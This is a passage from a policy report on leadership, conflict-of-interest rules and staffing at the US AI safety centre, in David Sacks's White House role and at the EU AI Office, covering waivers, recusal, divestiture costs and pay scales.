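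The centre faced another test in June, when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Fall had briefings and technical meetings, and his staff seem to have tested one of the models days before it went offline. But Transformer attributed the decision mainly to a struggle among people close to the president.

The centre had more say over how the restrictions ended. A US official told Axios that the centre and the National Security Agency had judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, which led to further fixes before the models returned on 1 July (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026). Mitchell reported in July that Anthropic gave a more flattering account, in which the centre's researchers had tested both its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The centre could have reached both judgements at different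 stages, but without a published assessment, outsiders cannot check which account is closer to its findings.

Fall resigned on 20 July, and the department did not explain why (Financial Express, 2026). That month the White House had launched Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of software weaknesses across agencies, without including the centre, according to *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* (NDTV). This might well have frustrated Fall, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

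A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that Raman had spent several weeks reviewing candidates. But when the department announced Fall as "the next Director" in April, it praised the scientific leadership he would bring and did not suggest that the appointment was temporary. He may have privately agreed to a short stay. Khanna's letter repeats a claim that the White House abruptly ousted both Burns and Fall, but the news reports it cites on Fall's departure describe a resignation. The evidence that the White House forced Burns out is much stronger.

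### An acting director and an informal chain of command

Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had been sworn in as director of NIST only three weeks before he also became acting head of the centre. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks. The Associated Press found the post still unfilled on 8 November, and there is no sign of an appointment since.

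The centre has had to share its leader with NIST, a much larger agency that is a full-time job to run. This might not affect routine testing, which the staff can do without him. It matters more when another part of government wants to change or ignore a finding, because the centre then needs someone with the time and standing to argue.

Two former officials revealed to the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads.

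Some people think this could help the centre by giving it more prominence and perhaps more money. That is plausible, given how little influence it had in June. The UK institute has also moved closer to its head of government. Critics worry that officials could change or tone down findings that might embarrass the industry or the president. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argued that treating model safety as a national security issue encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

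The critics' worry is more serious because the arrangement is informal. Suppose the centre finds that an American model can help an amateur build a biological weapon, and a White House aide asks it to soften the wording. If the centre had a written duty to report to that office, Congress could ask who received the draft and what they changed, but a phone call from someone with no official authority over the centre might leave no record.

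The people giving these instructions are also replaced quickly. Cairncross lost his own job in November, as Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reported. His successor, Kirsten Davies, had been a senior cybersecurity executive at several companies, including Unilever. She could support a return to publishing, but no decision has been reported.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee approved, would make the centre harder to abolish by writing its role into law. It would also order a study of moving the centre out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed putting it in the Energy Department, which has experience of national security work and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. A law of this kind would not protect a director in Burns's position unless it also set a fixed term or limited the grounds for dismissal.

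### Precaution or political test

The case for keeping Burns out of the job was reasonable. He had come straight from Anthropic, which was in a legal fight with the government, and the centre would soon have to test Mythos, the company's most dangerous model. Selling all his shares would not have ended his friendships there or prevented him from going back. If he had cleared Mythos, critics would have accused him of favouring Anthropic, and a harsh report might have looked like an attempt to prove his loyalty to the administration.

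But officials could have seen all this from his CV. If they were worried about a conflict of interest, they should have raised it before he resigned from Anthropic, sold or forfeited shares and moved house. According to MeriTalk's summary of the Post's report, the White House acted once it realised he had worked for Anthropic. If so, either nobody had told the right people or the department had not expected them to object. Nothing reported so far suggests that an ethics official opposed him or that anyone offered him recusal as an alternative.

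The administration has also tolerated other ties to the industry. It let David Sacks advise the president on AI under waivers for some of his investments, and Christiano still advised the centre two months after joining the OpenAI Foundation's board. Christiano's case is not an exact comparison, because an adviser has less power than a director, but his tie to OpenAI is current, while Burns had left Anthropic. Burns had also worked for OpenAI, but the reported objections concern only Anthropic.

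Ball wrote that "Burns was bumped because of his association with Anthropic" and called the decision "a dumb but predictable own goal". He had worked for the same administration, which makes his criticism harder to dismiss as partisan, but he was giving his interpretation and did not claim first-hand knowledge of the decision.

Some evidence counts against a blanket political ban on Anthropic. The department renegotiated its testing agreement with the company within two weeks of removing Burns, and the National Security Agency was already using its model. But buying or testing a company's product is different from giving its former employee authority. The best test would be whether the White House accepted someone for the same job who had just left OpenAI or xAI. If it did, the political explanation would be very hard to reject, but it has not announced such a candidate.

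On the present evidence, the political explanation is more convincing, and poor coordination accounts for the timing. Some officials may have been sincerely concerned about conflicts of interest, but that does not explain why they went straight to removal when the usual remedies were available.

### What recusal could have achieved

Burns would probably have had to stay out of some Anthropic matters anyway. Under the ordinary federal impartiality rule, an official should not work on a specific matter involving a company they left within the past year if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, unless the agency gives permission. The rule applies even to someone who has sold every share.

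By May 2026 the centre had testing agreements with five American companies. If Burns had stood aside from work on Anthropic's models, he could still have led the work on the other four companies' models and on Chinese models. If he also had OpenAI shares and did not sell them, he could have led the work on only three of the American companies' models. In either case, he could have hired researchers, pressed for funding and improved the centre's general methods.

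Recusal would have been harder than it looks from the number of companies involved, because Anthropic took up so much of the government's attention that summer. In June the centre had to decide whether Anthropic's new safeguards were good enough for its models to return to the market. Burns would have had to stay out of that decision, the most important of the year, and someone else would have had to explain it to the White House.

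Christiano, then still head of AI safety, was the obvious person to take over. He had left OpenAI five years earlier, so his conflict of interest would have been much weaker than Burns's. But a former OpenAI researcher would then have decided when a rival's products could go back on sale. A small centre that recruits from a few companies will often face this problem. It would have been safer to name a deputy from NIST or the national laboratories in advance, with full authority over Anthropic's models and no duty to consult Burns.

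General rules are harder to separate by company, because a decision about how dangerous a model must be before the government restricts it affects every developer, and Anthropic's model might be the first to reach that threshold. Keeping Burns out of that discussion would have wasted the knowledge the department had chosen him for, but including him would have left some room for suspicion. The centre could have reduced that suspicion by publishing its methods and having outsiders review them.

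Recusal would therefore have resolved most of the ordinary conflicts of interest, but with serious drawbacks during the dispute over Mythos. It could not have satisfied anyone who simply did not want a former Anthropic employee to run a government agency.

### The next candidate's calculation

Suppose another researcher at a frontier company has $1 million in unvested shares and is considering the director's job. She loses the shares on the day she resigns, whether she serves as director for three years or four days. At the highest federal salary for the post, four days' work would pay her about $3,500 before tax. She may accept the financial loss for the sake of the mission, but she still needs to know that she will get to do the work.

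Candidates from companies on bad terms with the president have the most to fear. Candidates from other companies would have to consider how quickly relations can change, since a company in favour in the spring may be in a public quarrel by the autumn. A candidate who expects this may avoid criticising the administration, which would weaken the centre's political independence, or may stay in her current job, which would leave the centre without the expertise it needs.

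The long vacancy is only weak evidence of such a deterrent effect. The White House may have delayed the appointment while it decided where the centre belonged, or good candidates may have declined because of the centre's budget and lack of influence. The Commerce Department has not published how many people it approached or why any of them refused.

The government could reduce the risk with little effort by getting the White House's written approval before asking anyone to resign from a company. It could also finish the ethics review first, so that a candidate knows which shares she must sell and which decisions she must avoid. Neither step would bind a president who later changed his mind. Promising several months' salary after an early dismissal would help with rent and moving costs, but because of federal pay limits it would replace only a small part of the equity she lost.

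## David Sacks, who advised the White House under conflict-of-interest waivers

The White House gave David Sacks written permission to shape AI policy while he kept hundreds of technology investments, about a year before it pushed out Collin Burns, reportedly over Burns's past work at Anthropic. Sacks is a venture capitalist who worked at PayPal in its early days and started the investment firm Craft Ventures in 2017. Donald Trump named him "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024, and he held the post until March 2026.

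Sacks influenced the policy under which the US centre worked, though he never ran a safety body himself. He helped draft the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which gave the centre some of its duties. He had far more influence over the industry, and far more money invested in it, than a director of the centre did.

### What the law forbids

The main American conflict-of-interest law, section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code, is a criminal statute. An official breaks it by taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter while knowing that he has a financial interest in it. Giving advice counts as taking part, even if the adviser signs nothing. According to GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, the interests of a spouse, a minor child, a general partner, an outside employer or a prospective employer count as the official's own. Sacks remained a general partner at Craft,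 so he had to consider the firm's holdings as well as his personal ones.

A "particular matter" can involve a single company, such as a test of an Anthropic model, or a whole class of companies, such as a rule for all frontier developers. The statute does not cover policy aimed at the economy in general. The matter must also have a direct and predictable effect on the official's interest. The size of the gain or loss is irrelevant, as the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, noted in a complaint to the Justice Department's inspector general.

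An official with a conflict of interest can comply by selling the holding, staying out of the matter or getting a waiver. To get a waiver, the official must disclose the interest in full to whoever is responsible for the appointment. That person must then decide, in writing and in advance, that the interest is "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect the integrity of the official's work. Agencies normally consult the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees these rules across the executive branch, but they make the decision themselves. The White House counsel made the decision for Sacks.

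Selling shares that have risen a lot can mean a large tax bill, so Congress lets officials postpone it. An official who obtains a "certificate of divestiture" before the sale and puts the proceeds into Treasury securities or broad investment funds within 60 days pays no capital gains tax until she sells those investments. Sacks was a special government employee, a temporary category that is not eligible for this deferral.

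Even if Burns sold her shares, the one-year rule on former employers would also have kept her out of some Anthropic matters. The restriction lasts two years if the former employer made her an unusual payment as she entered government, and letting her unvested shares vest early can count as one.

### The 130-day official

A special government employee is someone the government expects to need for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. The status lets agencies bring in experts who would not give up their careers. A company may keep paying such a person even for time spent on government work, which is normally a crime. Public Citizen's *David Sacks' Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve* described the status as an exemption from key anti-corruption laws. That description is correct for the ban on outside pay, but section 208 expressly covers special government employees.

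Sacks asked for this arrangement. He wanted to split his time equally between Washington and Silicon Valley, and he took no government salary. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports that the White House had scaled back the job because he would not divest from Craft or work full time.

A year has about 250 working days, so an exactly half-time job would use about 125 of the 130 days allowed. Any day with more than trivial government work counts, including one spent answering White House emails in California, so there is very little room. In September 2025 Warren and seven other members of Congress asked Sacks for a list of the days he had worked. According to the letter from Senator Warren's office (2025), he would have reached the limit on 25 July if he had worked every business day. Craft said Sacks divided his weeks between Washington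 and Silicon Valley to stay within it. The exact count was not public, so outsiders could not check whether he had done so.

### Why private shares are harder

An official who owns shares in a listed company can usually sell them in a day at a known price. In an agreement published by the Office of Government Ethics, one nominee, a former senior adviser to Palantir's chief executive, promised to sell his Palantir stock within 90 days of confirmation and not to take part in matters involving the company until then.

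Shares in OpenAI or Anthropic have been much harder to sell while the companies were private. A sale may need the company's approval, or the company may allow staff to sell only at occasional organised sales. A buyer who knows that an official has a deadline to sell can ask for a discount.

Suppose a researcher has accepted a full-time post at the US centre and owns vested shares worth $1 million. For tax purposes, they cost her $200,000. If the shares are private, assume the only buyer available before she starts will pay 25% less than their estimated value. The table compares the two cases, using a federal capital gains rate of 20% and ignoring other taxes.

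| | Listed shares | Private shares |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Sale price | $1,000,000 | $750,000 |
| Taxable gain | $800,000 | $550,000 |
| Tax without deferral | $160,000 | $110,000 |
| Left after tax | $840,000 | $640,000 |
| Available to reinvest with deferral | $1,000,000 | $750,000 |

The deferral is worth a lot to her in either case, but it doesn't reduce the $250,000 discount. She could avoid the discount by waiting for the company's next organised sale. If that is seven months away, she must stay out of all matters affecting the company until then, including safety rules for frontier developers in general. Ian Hogarth's agreement with the British government dealt with a similar delay by fixing his sale price in advance.

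Even a small holding in a private company can require a waiver. The ethics regulations have long exempted up to $15,000 of publicly traded shares in matters involving specific companies, but not private shares. She could own $10,000 of Alphabet shares and still help test a Google model, but if she had owned $10,000 of Anthropic shares while the company was private, she would have needed a waiver before testing Claude.

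Unvested shares and options add further complications, many of which appear in an agreement published by the Office of Government Ethics (2025). Emil Michael, a technology executive nominated to run research at the Defense Department, had stakes in more than twenty private companies. He agreed to forfeit most unvested equity unless the companies let it vest before he took office, in which case he would face two years of recusal. The AI search company Perplexity could buy back his unvested stock for no more than he had paid. Some of his vested options expired three months after he left the company. Someone in that position must either pay to turn the options into shares, which she may be unable to sell, or lose the options.

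Officials can also change their promises to sell assets. In July 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent amended his ethics agreement so he could keep three holdings he had promised to sell, including a private equity fund (Office of Government Ethics, 2025).

### What Sacks sold and what he kept

The White House issued a waiver for Sacks's cryptocurrency interests on 5 March 2025. By then, he and Craft had sold more than $200 million of them, including at least $85 million of his own. *David Sacks and Craft Ventures Sell $200,000,000 Worth of Crypto-Related Investments* (Dolor, 2025) reports that they sold Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana, shares in the trading companies Coinbase and Robinhood, and stakes in specialist funds. Most of these were easy to sell, while the stakes they kept in private crypto companies were harder to sell.

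The president's counsel, David Warrington, reasoned that Sacks's private crypto holdings, which made up less than 3.8% of his investment assets, were too small to influence him. *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) lists the largest known holdings as BitGo, which stores digital assets for other firms, at about 2.5%, and the Bitcoin software company Lightning Labs, at 1.1%. The waiver, as quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*, covered "particular matters of general applicability". Under that wording, Sacks could help write rules for the whole crypto industry, but not decide on a contract for BitGo alone.

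A separate waiver dealt with AI. The New York Times dates it to March as well, but the White House did not post it until 13 June. Axios (2025) reported that Sacks was selling his holdings in Amazon and in companies that build large models or run huge data centres, such as xAI and Meta. The waiver let him keep the rest, again on the ground that it was "not so substantial" as to affect his work.

That reasoning depends on how rich the official is. Fortune (2025) put Sacks's net worth at about $2 billion. If all of that were investments, 3.8% would be $76 million. The researcher with $1 million of private shares might have another $250,000 in savings, so the shares would be 80% of her wealth. She would have little chance of a waiver on the same argument, even though Sacks's holding would be 76 times as large as hers.

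There is some logic to this, because a small proportional gain may matter less to someone who is already very rich. But $76 million is a lot of money, and the ethics regulations direct officials to consider the value of a holding as well as its share of a person's wealth. TechCrunch's *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service* reports that Kathleen Clark, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, objected that the crypto waiver gave percentages but no dollar amounts. Without the amounts, outsiders cannot tell whether Warrington's judgement was reasonable.

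### What reporters found in the filings

The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (November 2025) counted 708 technology investments that Sacks held directly or through Craft, 449 of them with ties to AI. The White House had labelled only 11 of the 449 as AI interests. It classed the other 438 as software or hardware companies, although they advertised AI products or services.

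Forty-one of the companies had AI in their names. The waiver described Palantir as "software as a service", though the company's website promotes its AI. White House lawyers had written that many of the software firms did not yet use AI in their core business "in any material way", but many probably would.

That classification explains how the White House could maintain that Sacks had sold, or begun to sell, more than 99% of his potentially conflicting holdings. The percentage depends on which holdings were counted as conflicting. A reasonable definition of an AI company would exclude a software company that just adds a chatbot, but include one whose main product is an AI agent. Sacks advised on the whole AI economy, so a definition limited mainly to model builders and data-centre owners was too narrow for his job, though it would have better suited a tester at the US centre.

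The Times also reported that Sacks worked to remove restrictions on foreign sales of American AI chips and negotiated a deal to send 500,000 of them to the United Arab Emirates. Most were to come from Nvidia, whose chief executive had become a close ally of his. Some White House officials feared that China would gain access to the chips. Sacks also promoted the GENIUS Act, which set rules for stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a constant price. BitGo works with the companies that issue them, and Craft's 7.8% stake would have been worth over $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation.

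Sacks hosts the podcast *All-In* with three other investors. He planned for it to host the July 2025 event at which Trump presented the AI Action Plan. The podcast asked potential sponsors for $1 million each in return for benefits including a private reception. Two people told the Times that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, stepped in to prevent the podcast from being the only host.

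Clark called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon granted in advance, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Public Citizen called on Sacks to resign. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist who wants AI development paused, raised an objection that selling the investments would not have resolved. He told NPR that his "bigger problem" was Sacks's judgement, because Sacks cared about the industry's dominance and neglected public safety.

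### Sacks's defence

Sacks replied that he had given up hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments at "a substantial cost to my net worth". This is plausible, because AI companies' valuations rose steeply during 2025 and, as a special government employee, he could not defer tax on what he sold. Even so, the investments he kept may have gained from his policies, and he could still have had a reason to want those companies to prosper.

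His spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, denied that any of his holdings had benefited from the Emirates deal or that the stablecoin law contained any "specific benefit" for BitGo. She also said that *All-In* lost money on the July event and that the private reception never took place. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said he had stayed out of matters affecting his interests until he sold them or received a waiver.

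Sacks also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. But according to Warren's letter, the crypto waiver recorded only that the White House had consulted the office, and emphasised that the decision belonged to the White House. Trump had dismissed the office's director a month earlier. Warren asked the office what it had recommended and whether it had been consulted before or after the dismissal. Hoffman said the office had determined which types of AI company Sacks should sell, which would be a real check if its reasoning were public.

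Several technology leaders defended Sacks, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Salesforce's Marc Benioff. Fortune made a more general case, asking whether Washington can have "competence without conflict" and whether Americans would prefer AI policy to come from politicians who barely understand the industry. It also argued that a man worth $2 billion probably didn't join the government mainly to enrich himself.

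Nobody has shown that Sacks changed a decision to help one of his investments. He had favoured light regulation before he took the job, and someone with no shares could have made the same choices. But section 208 does not require proof of a changed decision, which is usually impossible to get. It keeps officials out of matters in which others would have to guess at their motives. The waivers, if valid, made his participation lawful, but people still had to guess at his motives.

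The White House could also have consulted Sacks about start-ups and chips while giving the chip negotiations and the stablecoin law to an official with no related holdings. That would have been slower, and Sacks might have refused a role with less authority.

### Influence after leaving the post

Sacks gave up his White House post in March 2026. AI Directory reported that he said he was no longer a special government employee after reaching the 130-day limit. He became co-chair, with Michael Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose members include the heads of Nvidia and Meta, according to AllMind AI. Sacks remained a partner at Craft.

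The law is more lenient with advisory committees. A special government employee on one can receive a waiver if the need for that person's services outweighs the potential conflict, however large the holding. This makes sense for a council that only writes reports, since it needs people who know the industry and has no power to carry out its own advice. It is less suitable for a member whom the president consults personally.

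On 21 May, Trump abandoned an executive order on AI that he was about to sign. *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (TechCentral.ie, 2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, says that Sacks stopped the order with a last-minute phone call to Trump because the industry feared it would be too burdensome. Others may also have influenced Trump, since Kahn's (2026) article is headlined *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*.

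The version Trump signed on 2 June gave testers at most 30 days for voluntary reviews of new models, down from 90 in the earlier draft. Sacks called the change a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying releases (MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026)). Many companies in Craft's portfolio build on other firms' models and could gain from getting them sooner, though Sacks had argued against delays for years.

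If Sacks was outside government in May, section 208 did not apply to his phone call, and leaving the post had freed him from the conflict rules while he kept much of his influence. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* described him as stepping back from daily involvement and said Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was continuing his work.

Sacks has argued for speed, but he supported the idea of slowing down when Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei spoke of it in September 2026. He wrote that they should stop pretending they needed "anyone else's permission".

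### Jay Clayton

In October 2026 Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the next AI czar and head of the new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies. Clayton had been a Wall Street lawyer, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, and then chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He has no background in the technology industry, as The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* noted.

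Clayton had fewer conflicts to resolve than Sacks, and he had already dealt with many of them in the usual way. When Trump nominated him as a prosecutor in March 2025, Clayton promised to sell his shares in Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and 18 other listed companies within 90 days. His ethics agreement (Office of Government Ethics, 2025) let him keep equity in the private crypto company Fireblocks if he stayed out of matters affecting it. The agreement was for that job, so his present holdings may differ.

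Still, his views are close to the industry's. He opposes a pause in AI development and told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". An intelligence chief worried about China could reach the same view without owning any technology shares.

Clayton also depends on others for technical judgement, and some of them have the kind of conflicts of interest that his appointment avoided. Emil Michael, whose ethics agreement covered those private companies, sits on the new force, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*. Sacks and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, still advise the president. The US centre could give Clayton technical advice from government employees, but a month after his appointment it still had only an acting director.

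## The European Commission's AI Office and its lead scientific adviser

The AI Office opened in 2024 without a lead scientific adviser, the post closest to a chief scientist in London. The Commission took more than two years to fill it. It appointed Alessandro Abate, an Italian computer scientist at Oxford, around August 2026, as the office gained its power to fine AI companies.

### A search of more than two years

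The Commission's original plan, which Euronews (2024) reported in May, included one adviser on science and another on international affairs. Within three weeks, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024), the office had filled all its leading posts except the scientific adviser and the head of its safety unit, which oversees the most capable models.

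The Commission had said it would recruit the adviser from outside, but by September it was looking for someone already working in the EU institutions (Bertuzzi, 2024, *European Commission turns inward searching for AI lead scientific adviser*). Petropoulos and Reddel objected in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that few officials could have the right credentials, and that good researchers would be reluctant to join an office without a respected scientist in charge. The Commission found nobody suitable inside and opened the post to outsiders in October (Bertuzzi, 2024, *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser*).

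Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed on 13 December 2024. According to the vacancy notice, the European Commission's *Objava slobodnog radnog mjesta glavnog znanstvenog savjetnika* (2024), the adviser reports to the office's director, develops tests and benchmarks for general-purpose models with the safety unit, and advises on the assessment of particular frontier models. The contract lasts four years, and the Commission can extend it by up to two years.

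Candidates for lead scientific adviser needed a doctorate or its equivalent, at least ten years in AI or a related field, and fifteen years of professional experience after their first degree, of which a doctorate could count for up to three. Experience of building frontier models was an advantage but not a requirement. Someone who graduated at 22 would normally have to be 37 or older, so a 33-year-old who had led the training of a frontier model could not apply.

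The notice also required EU citizenship, which excluded most Americans and any British researcher at Google DeepMind who didn't also hold an EU passport. EU rules allow exceptions, but the Commission had reason to avoid making one. In 2023 it chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, and she withdrew after a political backlash that included criticism from President Macron. Kroet (2025) recalled that episode in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, which reported that the AI post was still empty in May 2025 despite "dozens of applications".

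The post of lead scientific adviser was still vacant in December 2025, when the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse to head the safety unit (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). According to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience of telecoms policy, but no direct background in AI safety. The vacancy therefore mattered more than it would have under a unit head with that background.

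The Commission appointed Abate about twenty months after applications closed, and it is unclear whether he was among the original applicants. He is a professor of verification and control who works on mathematical ways of checking that a system will behave as required. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* mentions no job at a frontier company. The Commission therefore probably avoided the worst conflicts of interest, but also did without the recent inside knowledge that London and Washington had tried to gain through hiring.

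### Grades, contracts and take-home pay

The Commission employs technical staff mainly as officials, temporary agents or contract agents. Officials have permanent jobs, usually after passing a competitive examination. Temporary agents do similar work on fixed-term contracts and are on the same grades, which run from AD5 for new graduates to AD16 for the most senior managers. Contract agents belong to separate "function groups" with lower pay.

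*Chief Cybersecurity and Innovation Officer* (2026), an advertisement on EU Jobs Aggregator, gives the pay for grade AD11 as €12,907 to €14,604 a month. Each grade on the EU scale starts where the one below ends and spans about 13%, so the other AD figures in the table are estimates from the AD11 range. *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, put the adviser's basic pay at €13,500 to €15,000, probably using an older scale. The contract-agent figures come from the Joint Research Centre's *Project Officer* (2026), an advertisement for a fisheries scientist in the same function group.

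| Type of post | Grade | Basic pay per month |
|---|---|---|
| Contract agent, graduate level | FG IV | €4,449–€6,445 |
| Temporary agent in the compliance unit | AD5–AD12 | about €6,150–€16,500 |
| Lead scientific adviser | AD13 | about €16,500–€18,700 |

These jobs pay better than their basic salaries suggest. EU staff pay no national income tax on their salaries. Instead, they pay an EU tax, at rates rising from 8% to 45% across bands, and a further levy, normally of 6%. People who move to Belgium for the job can also get an expatriation allowance, worth 16% of basic salary and free of the EU tax. To qualify, they normally must not be Belgian or have lived or worked in Belgium in the five years ending six months before they start.

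A single adviser from abroad who started at the bottom of AD13 would have basic pay of €16,520 a month. If tax, the levy, and pension and insurance contributions together took 35% of that, a rough figure for this grade, she would keep €10,740. An allowance of €2,640 would bring her take-home pay to €13,380 a month, or about €160,000 a year. A Belgian who already lived in Brussels would get only the €10,740. If deductions were five percentage points higher, each would take home about €830 less a month.

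An ordinary employee in Belgium would need a gross salary of well over €25,000 a month to take home €13,380. The adviser would probably also take home more than the UK institute's chief research officer would from £230,000. Low pay therefore explains this vacancy less well than the age, nationality and procedural obstacles do, except for candidates with a lot of unvested equity.

Low pay is a much better explanation for shortages among the staff who run the tests. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) invited applications from contract agents for the AI Office, offering contracts of one year at first and up to six in total. A new evaluator on €4,449 a month earns about €53,000 a year before tax. Even with the allowance, that salary is a poor reason to leave a company and move a family to Brussels, especially when the first contract lasts only one year.

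Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that some candidates took other jobs while they waited months for an answer. An informal wish to balance the nationalities of the EU's 27 member states slowed hiring further. Even so, the safety unit had recruited Jan Brauner from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute. At least two people had moved from Brussels to the UK institute that year.

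### Staffing against the plan

The Commission planned for 140 staff when it set up the AI Office. Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted about 85 in December 2024, with only about 30 of them working on the AI Act. The office had 100 staff by May 2025. That autumn it hoped to reach about 160 by the end of the year, but in August 2026 a Commission official still put the total at about 145, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*.

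Counts of the safety unit differ slightly. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told the Parliament in 2026 that it had over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In late July, Stan (2026) reported 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Departures could explain the gap, or Virkkunen may have included people on secondment.

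Nearly all estimates from outside the Commission of the staff needed are much higher. Voss wanted more than 200 people applying the Act by 2025. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 for general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. These are judgements by people who favour strong enforcement, and none is based on records of how many staff a case takes, because the office had not yet brought a case.

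The Commission has been trying to expand the AI Office's staff. *L'AI Office si rafforza* (De Biase, 2026) described the summer's call as a search for 40 technical, legal and operational staff, and MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan for 53. The two figures may include some of the same posts.

Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who has worked closely on the Act, told Transformer that the salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" for AI experts. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface pointed to the small number of European specialists, many of whom prefer London, Paris or the United States. Raising pay would not solve that problem unless the Commission also relaxed the citizenship rule.

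When the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, researchers and campaign groups urged it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). By October, Voss was complaining that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

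### Shares, outside work and later jobs

The EU's Staff Regulations govern officials' private interests, and most of the same rules bind temporary and contract agents. Before hiring someone, the Commission must examine whether a personal interest could impair their independence. The adviser's vacancy notice required shortlisted candidates to declare such interests before the final interview, and the successful candidate to declare them again before starting. The White House seems to have looked at Collin Burns's ties to Anthropic at a later stage than this.

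Staff may not handle a matter in which they have a personal interest, including a family or financial one, that could impair their independence. They must report any such matter, and the Commission can reassign it. They also may not keep or buy a stake in a company under the Commission's authority if its type or size might compromise their independence. The regulations set no amount in euros, so an adviser with €5,000 of Google shares might be able to keep them, while one with €500,000 of vested Anthropic shares would very likely have to sell them or stay out of much of the job. A breach can lead to disciplinary action, up to dismissal.

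Outside work needs permission, and the Commission generally limits earnings from it to €10,000 a year after tax. These rules could affect a professor who wants to keep a university post. Oxford still describes Abate as a professor in its computer science department but does not say whether he is on leave.

Former staff must tell the Commission about any new job they plan to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the Commission's legitimate interests, the Commission may forbid it or attach conditions. If the Commission doesn't respond within 30 working days, the job is considered approved. For one year after leaving, directors and more senior officials are also barred, in principle, from lobbying former colleagues about matters they handled. An adviser at AD13 is probably not senior enough for this ban to apply. No rule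 automatically prevents a future adviser from joining a company the office has investigated.

### Sixty experts with public declarations

Abate also sits, or recently sat, on a separate body with stricter disclosure rules. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who serve for two years and can warn the AI Office about dangerous models (European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026)). Panel members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

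Applicants had to submit a declaration of interests, and the European Commission (2025) also asked about close family in its call. Members must update their declarations when their circumstances change. The AI Office can dismiss anyone who breaks the rules, under the regulation that set up the panel (European Commission, 2025). The European Commission publishes the declarations with members' biographies on a page last updated on 5 November.

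The citizenship rule for staff does not apply to the panel, so the office can get advice from people it could not easily employ. Thirteen of the panel's 60 members come from outside the EU, including Yoshua Bengio and two former OpenAI employees, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton. They advise part time, though, and cannot replace staff who work on a case every day.

It is unclear whether the ban on contracts applies to a member whose testing organisation is paid by an AI company. Marius Hobbhahn, another member, runs Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI's models before release. A narrow reading of the ban would cover only his personal contracts, while a broad one would exclude many of the people who know most about testing. Nothing suggests that Hobbhahn concealed anything. The Commission could remove the doubt by publishing its interpretation.

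The November list still includes Abate. If it is up to date, he works inside the office as an adviser while belonging to the outside panel that is supposed to alert it. This makes the panel slightly less independent of the Commission, though it is not a tie to a company. But without the panel, the public might have had no official account of Abate's interests, because the staff rules do not require the Commission to publish an adviser's declaration.

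### What legal powers change for recruits

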